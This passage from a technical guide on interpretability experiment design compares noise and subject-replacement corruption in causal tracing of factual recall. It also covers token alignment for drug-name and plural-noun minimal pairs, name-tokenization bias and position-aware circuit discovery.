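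Saynova and colleagues suggest that the original figures average over recall and guesswork. An equal mixture of the two would give falls of about (80 + 40) / 2 = 60% and (15 + 50) / 2 = 33%, close to the 60% and 35–45% in the first row. This calculation is rough because the largest falls may occur at different layers, and other mixtures could give similar numbers. The prompt sets also differ in content. PRISM covers seven relations, such as birthplace and citizenship, and CounterFact about 34. Some relations may depend more on the wording than others, even when the model knows the answer.

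The heuristics row averages over different behaviours. When the researchers separated the cues, blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of guesses based on a person's name but raised that of guesses based on the frame. If "has a citizenship of" alone leads the model to "Canada", a subject such as "Balo Windhair" can only make that answer less likely.

When a model guesses, it also seems to produce the answer in a different place than when it recalls the fact. Saynova and colleagues attribute the final prediction to late MLP layers at the end of the prompt for both kinds of guess, guesswork and heuristics recall. For guesswork this is a hypothesis, based on the tracing results and on how rarely the outputs of individual layers favoured the predicted word.

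### Limits of the sorting

The filters do not catch every guess, and the invented subjects give some idea of how many they miss. No filter caught 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident predictions about invented subjects. Because these subjects do not exist, the model must have used cues that the filters do not detect. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, for example, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of the 1,771 predictions were about capital cities, where the name filter does not apply but the sound of a city's name may suggest a country.

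These predictions make up about 17% of the total when combined with the 8,352 that matched exactly one kind of cue. The researchers left them out of the heuristics set. The same kinds of cue could also have been present in the exact-recall set, though the page-view threshold and the requirement of a correct answer offer some protection.

The results also depend on how probable the prediction is. The main comparison used the prompts whose predictions had the highest probabilities in each scenario. The end of the prompt had larger effects in the prompts whose predictions had the lowest probabilities. The researchers think their measure of confidence may need improvement, or that models process high- and low-probability predictions differently.

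Every PRISM template puts the subject first, except for a few about a person's field of work. At the last token of the name, the model has therefore not yet processed the relation and can only gather general information about the subject. In "The expertise of Marie Curie is", the relation comes before her name, so the model might retrieve the answer at the name. The PRISM results do not show whether the mechanism changes with this order. Geva and colleagues tested different orders and found that information from the relation reached the end of the prompt before information from the subject in each case, but they did not separate recall from guessing.

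Page views are an indirect measure of what a model has memorized, and they may be a worse one for newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, after excluding facts that seemed easy to guess. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage before it in the original article, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning steps they failed to recall 25% to 33%. In such frontier models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

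Low page views are therefore poor evidence that a recent model has not stored a fact, although they still help predict whether the model can retrieve it. This also complicates the confidence criterion, because a prediction that appears for only one of several paraphrases could be a guess or a stored fact that the model retrieves through only one wording. PRISM would count both as guesswork. Calderon and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so their results do not show where any of these facts are stored.

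The location may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The models could store facts differently, or they could appear to differ because one guesses more often, since guesses and recall gave different maps even within a single model. Building a separate PRISM dataset for each model and comparing only the exact-recall prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

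## Factual recall: noise, swapped subjects and neutral controls

Meng and colleagues corrupted their factual prompts by adding random noise to the subject, and Saynova and colleagues used the same method to compare recall with guessing. An experimenter could instead replace the subject with another real one, or with neutral words that suggest no particular answer. The three methods remove different information from the prompt, and the choice can affect whether the middle MLP layers stand out.

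### One prompt, three partners

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should lead to "Paris". Zhang and Nanda pair it with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", which should lead to "Kyoto". Both prompts have the same number of tokens and end in the same words, so "Tower" and "Temple" are at the same position. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, so a neutral control can replace it with three ordinary words.

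| Corruption | Input | Likely answer | What changes besides the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The original text, with random numbers added to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower" | A guess from "is in the city of" | The model can no longer tell that the subject is a tower, a landmark or even a series of real words |
| Another subject | Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of | Kyoto | The language the name seems to come from, the type of building, its fame, and the opening "The" |
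| Neutral words | The tall old brick tower is in the city of | A guess from the frame | The subject is no longer a name, and its words are more common |

All three remove the name along with the fact, so none of them can separate recall from a guess based on the name.

Replacing one word with another lets the experimenter choose what to trace. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching between two prompts about the Colosseum, one completed by its city and the other by its country. This locates the parts of the model that select which attribute to recall. Noise can't isolate that choice because it hides everything about the token at once.

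An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. Meng and colleagues added noise to each entry, drawing it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and repeated this ten times for each prompt. If the entries of an embedding average about zero, the noise vector is about three times as long as the embedding and almost perpendicular to it, as random vectors with many entries usually are. The sum is then √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as long as the original, and its cosine similarity to the original is 1/3.2 ≈ 0.32.

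Weaker noise preserves more of the original embedding. At one standard deviation the similarity is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and Meng and colleagues found that this noise had very little effect on the answer. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations gives a similarity of 0.5, and its effect was large enough for tracing but smaller than that of the normal noise. Noise therefore has to be strong to hide the subject, but strong noise produces embeddings that resemble no real token.

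### The comparison on paired facts

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise and replacement lead to the same conclusions. For factual recall they built PairedFacts, a set of 145 pairs of prompts taken from two collections by Meng and colleagues. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens and different answers, and each serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than the other prompt's answer. Zhang and Nanda did not screen the pairs for answers the model could have guessed.

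They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. With a replaced subject, no such peak stood out in either probability or logit difference. They also tried windows of three and ten layers, and the peak under noise was always two to five times as high as under replacement. The contrast was similar in GPT-2 large.

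The size of the peak also depends on how many layers are restored together. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, they saw a weak peak or none, whichever corruption they used. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring windows of three, five and ten layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Restoring a window may keep corrupted information from entering between the restored layers, or the layers may do something jointly that none does alone. In either case, the peak measures the effect of a group of layers and doesn't identify any single one.

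Replacement weakens the evidence for the middle layers but not for the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. When effects were measured by probability, the ratio was 1.74 under noise and 4.33 under replacement. When they were measured by logit difference, it was 0.77 under noise and 1.22 under replacement. The last token was therefore more prominent under replacement by both measures. These sums include the first few layers, which have large effects in GPT-2 on any task, so they are weak evidence about the middle layers in particular.

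Replacing tokens sometimes produces a sharper map than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda also gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved arithmetic problems and a third to complete, and corrupted the numbers in the third by each method. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers concentrated the effect up to four times more sharply than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

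Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, and noise when no suitable partner exists or the tokens can't be aligned. They explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which studies models that process both images and text, cites them for the stronger claim that noise can produce illusory results. The paper replaces words in the text and builds matched pairs of images that differ in one property.

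### Why the maps might differ

Some of the difference in height would arise even if noise did no damage. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 7 higher than the logit for "Kyoto" on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 7 lower on the Kinkakuji prompt. If noise removes all the model's information about the subject, the logit difference should be about zero on average. Now suppose restoring some MLP layers adds 3.5 to the logit difference in either corrupted run.

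- Under noise, the difference rises from 0 to 3.5, and the normalized effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5.
- Under replacement, it rises from −7 to −3.5, and the normalized effect is 3.5 / 14 = 0.25.

The same contribution looks twice as large under noise because replacing the subject introduces a competing answer that the patch has to overcome. The difference looks even larger when measured in probability. If "Paris" and "Kyoto" were the only possible answers, the patch would raise the probability of "Paris" from 50% to 97% under noise, but from 0.1% to 3% under replacement.

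This could account for the lower end of the two-to-fivefold range. It does not explain why the peak stops standing out from the other layers when Zhang and Nanda use logit difference, because halving every layer's effect would leave the shape of the curve unchanged.

The two corruptions also trace different information. The Eiffel Tower pair, like the Merkel and Biden prompts, keeps the type of subject constant, so patching between its prompts would miss a component that only registers "this is a famous landmark". Noise hides that the subject is a landmark, so restoring that component could help recover the answer. This is a second reason the middle-layer peak might partly reflect recognition of a familiar subject, with the exact city depending on layers that are harder to localize. A neutral partner such as "The tall old brick tower" would help test this. If the peak returned with that partner,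 recognition would be a good explanation, because the prompt contains only ordinary words and no added noise. If it did not, damage from the noise would become more likely.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that damage is part of the reason. They tested IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, either adding noise to S2 or replacing it with the indirect object's name. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average weight of 0.58 on IO. Replacement preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged, while noise left weights of 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. They interpret the divided attention as a sign of a disrupted mechanism. But this is weak evidence of damage, because a model should also divide its attention when no name repeats, as in an ordinary sentence about three people.

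In a second, more convincing experiment, restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference when the prompt was corrupted by replacement (a normalized score of 1.04), but only about half when it was corrupted by noise (0.49). Under noise, the name movers must therefore have received other corrupted information that restoring these heads could not correct. Noise also made head 0.10, which normally helps by detecting the repeated name, appear to harm the answer. This head reads the noisy embedding almost directly.

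On the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda report that the two methods find mostly different heads and that noise gives a much less readable map. The lists overlap more than this suggests, since three of the five heads with positive effects on the logit difference are the same. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for abnormal behaviour tentative. None of it comes from factual recall, so it does not establish that noise created the peak around layer 16.

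### A neutral control for a redefined word

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* uses neutral controls to measure how a word's familiar meaning interferes with a temporary one. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model then has to give a word related to "doctor". The target answer is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital". The neutral control replaces both occurrences of "doctor" with a word that has weak associations, such as "class".

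The score is the log-probability of the target minus that of the distractor. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, it was 8.03 on the conflict prompt and 16.78 on the neutral one, so the familiar meaning lowered the score by 8.75. Because "forest" and "hospital" are the candidate answers in both prompts, a general preference for one of them cannot explain the drop. The neutral word has its own meaning and frequency, so the study averages over six neutral words to depend less on any single choice. The average drop is 8.61.

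The patching experiment uses antonyms. The conflict prompt contains a game rule that "small" means "big", followed by a request for a synonym of "small", with "tiny" as the distractor. For each item, the experimenter chose a neutral prompt with the same target, distractor and token length, and copied residual-stream values from it into the conflict prompt. The values came from the positions of "small" and "big" in the definition and of "small" in the question. Recovery is scaled so that 0 is the conflict prompt's score and 1 is the neutral prompt's.

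| Model | Both occurrences of "small" | "big" only | All three | All three, with "big" taken from another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | −1.99 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.34 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.87 | 0.06 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

**Patching where the tokens differ.** The two prompts differ only at the two occurrences of "small". Copying the neutral values into both positions before the first layer makes every later value the same as in the neutral run, so recovery is exactly 1 whatever the model does internally. In the next few layers, little information about the word has reached other positions, so the patch still comes close to replacing the input. The study found strong recovery near the input when it chose the best layer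 separately for this pair of positions.

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, too, restoring the residual stream at all the subject's tokens before the first layer completely undoes either the noise or the replacement. Such a result would show where the inputs differ, which the experimenter already knew.

To make the comparison fairer, the study tests every combination of positions at the layer where patching all three together works best. In three of the five models, that is layer 2 or 3, early enough for the patch to act largely as a change of input. The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B support this reading. Patching only the "small" in the definition gives a recovery of −2.46, and patching only the one in the question gives −2.35. If each patch acts like a change of word, the prompt now defines one word and asks about another, so the definition no longer applies and the model has more reason to answer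 "tiny". The results from the middle of the network (layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 15 in the instruction-tuned Qwen) are more informative about the mechanism.

"Big" occurs at the same position in both prompts, so its residual stream is identical in the two runs before the first layer, and patching it at that point has no effect. In later layers, the two streams can differ only because attention has moved information to that position from earlier words, especially the word being defined. Patching at those layers therefore transfers context without changing the token's identity.

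This patch alone has a small effect in four models and a large negative effect in the fifth. Adding it to patches at the other two positions raises recovery by 0.11 to 0.36. This gain is better evidence about internal processing than the high recovery at "small", because the patch does not change an input word. The gain on held-out items was positive in 83% to 100% of 200 random splits, depending on the model, but the 95% intervals for the two instruction-tuned models include zero.

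The last column of the table is harder to interpret. Taking the value at "big" from another item lowered recovery in all 142 combinations of item and model. But the other item usually has a different target, such as "cold", so the swap changes both the answer word and its context. The target's logit fell by a further 6.3 to 15.1, as expected if the patch brought in a wrong answer. The study acknowledges that separating the two explanations requires a donor item with the same target. Its patching results also cover only small models and antonyms, the kind of redefinition that caused the least interference.

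### When noise is still useful

The main argument for noise is convenience. Noise needs no second subject, leaves every word in place, and in principle works for any subject. A replacement subject must have the same number of tokens as the original and a different answer that the model also predicts correctly. Meng and colleagues could trace 1,000 prompts with noise, whereas PairedFacts has 145 pairs.

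But the model never encountered noised embeddings in training, so a drop in performance may combine missing information with damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads the rest of the model. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, as "Kinkakuji Temple" does, or give later layers a combination of signals that did not occur in training, as noise might. Meng and colleagues also tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and it was still strong enough for tracing. Such noise is statistically closer to real embeddings, but a random draw still does not correspond to a word.

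Li and Janson replace a component's value with a constant chosen to minimise the resulting loss. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this loss was typically 89% of that from using a matched prompt with different names, 33% of that from mean ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation. By this standard, most of the apparent importance under zero or mean ablation was spoofing, and matched prompts introduced little of it. The comparison did not include noise. Li and Janson also report that their method identifies the important components for factual recall better than earlier work. They object to matched prompts because suitable pairs have to be designed for each task, which may be impossible for some behaviours.

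Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, but it is still used for factual recall. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied noise of three standard deviations to two models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They went through 390 records to find 256 usable ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 581 to find the same number for Mixtral. Some records failed because an answer took more than one token or the original score was too small. Others failed because noise lowered the score too little, so noise doesn't work for every subject in practice.

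Lu and colleagues restored one expert's contribution in Qwen3, which raised the logit difference by 0.46. As a control, they inserted the same expert's contribution from an unrelated fact, which changed the logit difference by −0.03. If the patch had only repaired general damage from the noise, the unrelated contribution should have helped too. They used a single random draw per prompt and list this as a limitation.

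*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses noise, on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It finds a peak at the subject's last token and checks it with a gradient-based estimate and by disabling MLP layers. Agreement between the methods makes it less likely that noise alone produced the peak at that location, at least in those models, but it does not resolve the disagreement over GPT-2 XL.

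Software has also made partner prompts easier to obtain. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, can generate corrupted prompts automatically, for example by swapping the entity the answer depends on. This weakens the argument from convenience. However, the new name may still differ from the original in fame, apparent language or type of landmark, so the experimenter has to check what else the swap changed.

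## Drug names and plural nouns: matching token counts and word boundaries

Replacing one word with another can break token alignment, because the new word may take more tokens than the old one. Two studies from 2026, one using invented drug names and the other using singular and plural nouns, discarded every pair whose tokens did not align. This keeps the prompts comparable, but the results cover a narrower range of words.

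### How one extra token breaks a pair

Suppose a tokenizer splits "ampicillin" into two tokens and "dimicillin", an invented name, into three. (The splits are only an illustration.)

| Position | Prompt about ampicillin | Prompt about dimicillin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is | Is |
| 1 | ampi | dim |
| 2 | cillin | ic |
| 3 | effective | illin |
| 4 | and | effective |
| 5 | appropriate | and |
| 6 | for | appropriate |
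| 7 | treating | for |
| 8 | infections | treating |
| 9 | ? | infections |
| 10 | | ? |

Copying the value at position 7 from the first run into the second replaces the value computed at "for" with one computed at "treating". At position 3, the patch replaces the value at the end of the drug name with one computed at "effective". The final question mark, where the model is about to answer, is at position 9 in the first prompt and position 10 in the second.

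Padding the shorter prompt with dummy tokens makes the prompts equally long but does not solve the problem. A dummy token at the end leaves every word where it was. One at the start lines up "effective" and everything after it, but puts "Is" opposite "dim". Adding a real word, as in "Is the ampicillin effective", lines up the same words but creates a second difference between the prompts.

Two prompts can also have equal length by coincidence. If the ampicillin prompt asked about a condition that takes two tokens instead of one, both prompts would have 11 tokens, but the words between the drug and the condition would still be offset by one position between the prompts. *CircuitKIT* aligns token lengths automatically because the search methods it supports subtract one run's values from the other's at each position. These methods require both prompts to have the same token count and answer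 position. The coincidental pair meets both requirements, so an experimenter also has to check the positions of the words.

### Stems and affixes

The World Health Organization standardizes many of the word parts, or affixes, in drug names. For example, "-cillin" marks a class of antibiotics. A model can therefore guess what a drug does from its affix. *What's in a Name?* tests how far models rely on this. It takes the names of 653 real drugs, each with a different affix, and replaces the affix, the rest of the name (the stem), or both with invented strings.

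| Condition | Stem | Affix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | real | real | ampicillin |
| NR | invented | real | dimicillin |
| RN | real | invented | ampiglimto |
| NN | invented | invented | dimiglimto |

The N stands for "nonce", a word made up for the occasion. In one task, the model chooses among the right definition, two wrong ones and "non-existent drug". In the other, it answers yes or no to a question like the one in the table of tokens. The researchers made ten invented versions of each drug name and recorded the probability p of the right definition or of "Yes".

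The four conditions separate the contributions of the two parts. The affix score is

(p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN),

and the stem score replaces p_NR with p_RN. A third score covers what the model knows only from the complete name, and the three add up to 1. If the probabilities for RR, NR, RN and NN are 0.80, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.20, the affix score is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, the stem score is 0.05/0.60 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.25 belongs to the whole name.

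In the definition task, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the affix for 120 drugs and mainly on the whole name for 115. For 384 others it did not reliably distinguish the real name from a fully invented one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the affix for 206 drugs.

Patching requires token alignment, unlike these comparisons, which use only the model's answers. Invented names make alignment hard. Tokenizers keep frequent strings whole and break up unfamiliar ones, so an invented name often takes more tokens than a real name with the same number of letters. Token count would then vary with the target factor, whether a part of the name is real. The researchers matched the invented stems to the real ones in length, but this does not guarantee equal token counts.

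For the patching experiments, they therefore kept a set only if its four names had equal token counts and its four complete prompts did too. They also required p_RR − p_NN to be above 0.1, because if a model responds the same way to a real drug and an invented one, there is no difference for patching to explain. The two filters left 168 sets covering 56 affixes, or about 9% of the affixes in the study. The study does not report how many sets each filter removed, but the probability filter likely accounts for much of the loss, given how many drugs the models could not reliably tell from invented words.

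### Where the affix matters

The researchers copied one value at a time from an NR run into an NN run, for example from "dimicillin" into "dimiglimto". In OLMo, copying had large effects at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Copying from RN to NN, which restores the real stem instead of the real affix, had much weaker effects everywhere. The researchers concluded that the model first gathers information about the affix at the end of the name and later moves it to the end of the prompt.

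In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, patching had an effect at the same two places, and the effect of the stem was again weak. The researchers also tested Meditron3, a medical version of the same Qwen model, on the definition task. Patching the last token of the name raised the probability of the right definition by up to 0.18, at layer 4. Patching the token before it raised the probability by up to 0.09, and patching earlier tokens of the name raised it by at most 0.02. At the end of the prompt, the largest effect was 0.27, at layer 25.

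Part of the first result follows from the design. The names "dimicillin" and "dimiglimto" differ at the end, so patching there at an early layer partly swaps the input. But in Meditron3 the effect was largest at layer 4, not at the first layer. By then the last token seems to carry information that it lacked at the input, perhaps about the earlier letters of the affix.

The study also separated drugs by how the model recognized them. For drugs the model recognized by their affix, copying from the real name had about the same effect as copying from an invented name with the real affix. Copying from the real name had a larger effect for drugs the model knew as whole names. These results fit the scores from the models' answers, and separating the drugs avoids averaging over ones that the model handles differently.

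The alignment rule matches the number of tokens in each name but not where the token boundaries fall, so the last token could contain the whole affix in one name and only part of it in the other. A stricter rule would also require a token boundary between stem and affix in all four names, but this might leave few sets.

The researchers tested for a related problem by comparing each drug's affix score with two measures of tokenization: the distance between the token boundaries and the stem-affix boundary, and the number of tokens relative to an ideal split. Neither correlated significantly with the affix score in any of six combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that odd splits do not explain the reliance on affixes in the models' answers. It is weaker evidence about the patching results, because they come from a much smaller set of names and depend on what happens at particular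 tokens.

### Singular and plural nouns

In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule to subject-verb agreement. They patch features from a sparse autoencoder between prompts such as "The schoolgirl near the iceberg" and "The schoolgirls near the iceberg", and measure the change in the model's preference between "is" and "are". The patch covers every position except the first and the last, so an extra token in the plural would put most of the patch at the wrong positions.

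Misalignment would be especially harmful here because even slight errors from misplaced values could hide the small differences under study. In one comparison, two ways of scaling a patch gave results that differed by 0.160 logits on average, whereas the patches typically change the logit difference by 3 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues check three things in each pair of five-word prompts:

- All five word boundaries are at the same token positions in both prompts.
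- The tokens after the subject are identical.
- "Is" and "are" each add exactly one token and do not change how the tokenizer splits the words before them.

They state that equal total length is not enough. The stricter rule probably makes little difference in their own prompts, because only the subject changes and no later word can offset an extra token in it. It would matter more in prompts where two words change at once, such as the drug and the condition.

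For their largest set, the researchers listed 280 nouns with regular plurals and divided them into 70 non-overlapping blocks of four. In each block, two nouns serve as subjects and two as the distracting second noun. Two subjects, two second nouns, four prepositions, and two forms of the second noun (singular or plural) give 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 pairs per block. The researchers reserved eight blocks for planning, and the other 62 supplied 62 × 32 = 1,984 pairs.

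Only 252 of those pairs (13%) met every requirement. The first stage removed most of them, leaving 337. To pass that stage, a pair's tokens had to align, the model had to rank the right verb above the wrong one in both prompts, and the autoencoder had to reproduce the model's internal values closely enough to leave its output nearly unchanged. Later stages removed pairs for which the alternative patches did not meet the study's conditions.

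The study reports the loss due to alignment separately for three smaller sets, but not for this set. In Gemma-2-2B, alignment reduced 128 prompts to 120, a loss of 6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced 768 prompts to 600 (22%) in one set and 512 pairs to 382 (25%) in another. The checks on the model's answers and the autoencoder then reduced those 382 pairs to 158, removing more pairs than alignment had. The sets differ in both nouns and tokenizers, and either difference could explain the larger losses in Llama.

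Pairs are also lost in groups. In the set of 512 pairs, each subject noun occurs in two pairs, so losing 130 pairs means losing 65 of the 256 subjects. In the largest set, each subject occurs in 16 pairs, and a single plural with an extra token would remove all 16. A regular plural adds an "s", which often takes a separate token when the plural is rare. Here too, the nuisance factor tends to vary with the target factor, and the remaining nouns are likely to be more common than those in the original list.

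### Which names pass the filter

Researchers usually avoid these problems with personal names by using only single-token names, as in the original IOI prompts. Mueller and colleagues kept a single-token rule in their 2025 benchmark. A 2023 study of factual recall used athletes whose names take two tokens. This rule is nearly as strict, because if the name consists of a first name and a surname, each must be a single token.

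Such rules favour White and male names. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, used BERT's tokenizer to count the tokens in each of 5,748 first names from US voter files. White and male names were much more likely than other names to be single tokens, and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa gave similar results. Earlier research had found that White male names are also the most frequent in training text.

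They then tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's behaviour, separately from the race, ethnicity and gender associated with the name. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token count, and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about social situations where the right answer does not depend on the name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With "Nichelle", for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". They repeated this for 736 words, and the resulting rates formed a profile for each name.

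If a model treated two groups of names alike, a simple classifier should identify a name's group from its profile only about half the time. For BERT, the classifier's accuracy was close to 100% in almost every comparison. This held for names of the same length from different demographic groups and for names of different lengths from the same group, such as one-token and three-token Black female names. However, the classifier could not tell single-token Asian male names from single-token Asian female names. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 followed the same pattern but were weaker.

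These findings make it unsafe to assume that a result for single-token names applies to all names, but they do not show that IOI circuits differ between names. The main results come from a version of BERT trained on questions about people's behaviour, and answering those questions gives a model more reason to use associations with a name than copying the name does. IOI also gives a more direct reason for doubt, because a model has to combine several tokens to recognize a name split into several tokens and produce those tokens in sequence to repeat it. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examines unequal support for names in large language models.

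A name's token count also depends on the model. "Nancy" is a single token for BERT, but An and Rudinger report that RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it into "N" and "ancy". These two models' tokenizers usually include the space before a word in its token, so a name may split differently at the start of a prompt than in the middle. The experimenter should therefore count tokens in the finished prompts, separately for each model.

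Matching token counts within each pair is less restrictive than requiring single tokens, because it allows pairs of long names, but it can introduce its own bias. In the drug study, a drug common enough to be a single token would rarely have the same token count as an invented name, so the alignment rule probably favoured rarer drugs. OLMo tended to rely slightly more on the affix for rarer drugs in the definition task (the correlation between affix score and frequency was −0.21). The aligned sets may therefore overrepresent the affix shortcut, although the probability filter could have had the opposite effect by removing drugs that the model hardly knows. A researcher could check this by comparing the frequencies and affix scores of the 56 drugs with those of all 653.

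### Aligning by labelled spans

An experimenter can label the parts of each prompt and compare parts with the same label, rather than discard prompts. The drug study does a simple version of this when it averages over names of different lengths, grouping results under labels such as "last token of the drug name". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a general method for finding circuits.

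Automatic searches usually add up an edge's importance over all token positions. This can hide an important edge when opposite effects at two positions cancel, as they can between name orders. It can also rank a minor edge too highly, because a score of 1 at each of 12 positions adds up to more than a score of 10 at a single position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both cancellation and overestimation on IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges with and without letting scores at different positions cancel out. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different samples of prompts. The corresponding figures for overestimation were 17.5% and 3.6%.

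Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores every edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which an attention head reads from earlier positions. This is simple if all prompts come from one template with fixed token counts. For other prompts, they use a schema, which is an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could have the label "Subject", and in another prompt the same label could cover "Black Plague". The search then has four steps:

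1. Score the edges on each prompt at its actual token positions.
2. Add up the scores within each span, so that a subject of any length gets one score per edge.
3. Average these scores over all prompts and choose the edges of the circuit.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, translate each chosen edge back into all the token-level edges that its spans cover.

Suppose an edge has scores of 0.3 and 0.6 at the two tokens of one drug name, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at the three tokens of another. Summing within each name gives 0.9 and 0.8, so the average for the span "drug name" is 0.85. Averaging by position would combine the 0.6 from the end of the first name with the 0.2 from the middle of the second. Opposite effects can still cancel when scores are summed within a span, but only among the few tokens of that span.

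They tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and on a gender bias test with 33 templates in Llama-3-8B. They measured faithfulness as the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same next token as the full model. Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than ordinary ones. On the greater-than task, which needed no schema, the number of edges fell by orders of magnitude. They did not run that task on Llama-3-8B because its tokenizer did not suit the prompts.

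Dividing prompts into spans requires judgement, and Haklay and colleagues found that a language model could do it about as well as a person. It did better when they told it which tokens most influenced the answer. In the greater-than task, the human schema and the automatic schema made with this information both split the starting year into its first two and last two digits. An automatic schema made without it put all four digits in one span, and its smaller circuits were less faithful. In Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas for IOI slightly outperformed the human one. The researchers suggest this is because the human schema came from earlier research on GPT-2 small.

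The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so a schema that labels the two opening names in IOI as the indirect object and the subject cannot cover both ABBA and BABA prompts. Labels such as "first name" and "second name" would work for both, but each would mark the right answer in half the prompts and the wrong answer in the other half.

Labelled spans let experimenters combine prompts of different lengths, but they do not fully solve the problem of a pair whose two prompts differ in length. PEAP estimates the effect of a patch from the difference between the clean and corrupted values at the same position, so the two prompts in a pair still have to line up. For the gender-bias prompts, the researchers used averages over the prompt set instead of a single corrupted partner. With "ampicillin" and "dimicillin", an experimenter could patch from the last token of one name to the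 last token of the other, and from each later word to its counterpart. The patches would then match corresponding words, but the model would still have processed one more token in the second prompt. If invented names usually take more tokens than real ones, this would confound the effect of the name with the effect of length, and the experimenter would have to balance the lengths across the two conditions.

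## Building matched and counterbalanced pairs

Each of the six cases so far began with a result that had more than one possible explanation. The table lists the factors that each original experiment confounded, how researchers separated them, and what remained of the claim.

| Case | What the experiment mixed together | What separated it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying in GPT-2 small | The name to avoid and its place in the sentence | Source prompts that cross name and place | GPT-2 uses both, mainly place |
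| Repetition of the correct name | The repeated name and the subject | Prompts that also repeat the indirect object | GPT-2 still usually prefers the right name, but the circuit's score was partly an artefact |
| Name order and wording | Different orders and wordings, in one average | Circuits for single prompts | Many shared heads, with different connections and signals |
| Factual recall | Recalled facts and guesses | Invented and obscure subjects | The middle-layer peak holds for recalled facts |
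| Noise on the subject | Missing information and damage | Real subjects as replacements | The subject's last token matters, but the middle-layer peak is in doubt |
| Drug names | Whether a name is real and how many tokens it has | Names with equal token counts | The affix matters most at the name's last token, in a narrow set of names |

Preventing such problems is easier than diagnosing them later, and the methods predate language models. Linguists use minimal pairs such as "bat" and "pat" to show that one sound can distinguish two words. In J. R. Stroop's 1935 colour-naming task, people name the ink colour of a printed word that may name a different colour. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* bases its neutral controls on this logic.

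### From a question to a set of prompts

1. Name the target factor as a difference between two prompts, such as a singular or a plural subject, and check that the change does what it should. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a multilingual collection of minimal pairs, gives the example of Turkish, where plural marking on the verb is optional. A pair that treats the singular verb as an error would penalize a model for acceptable Turkish.
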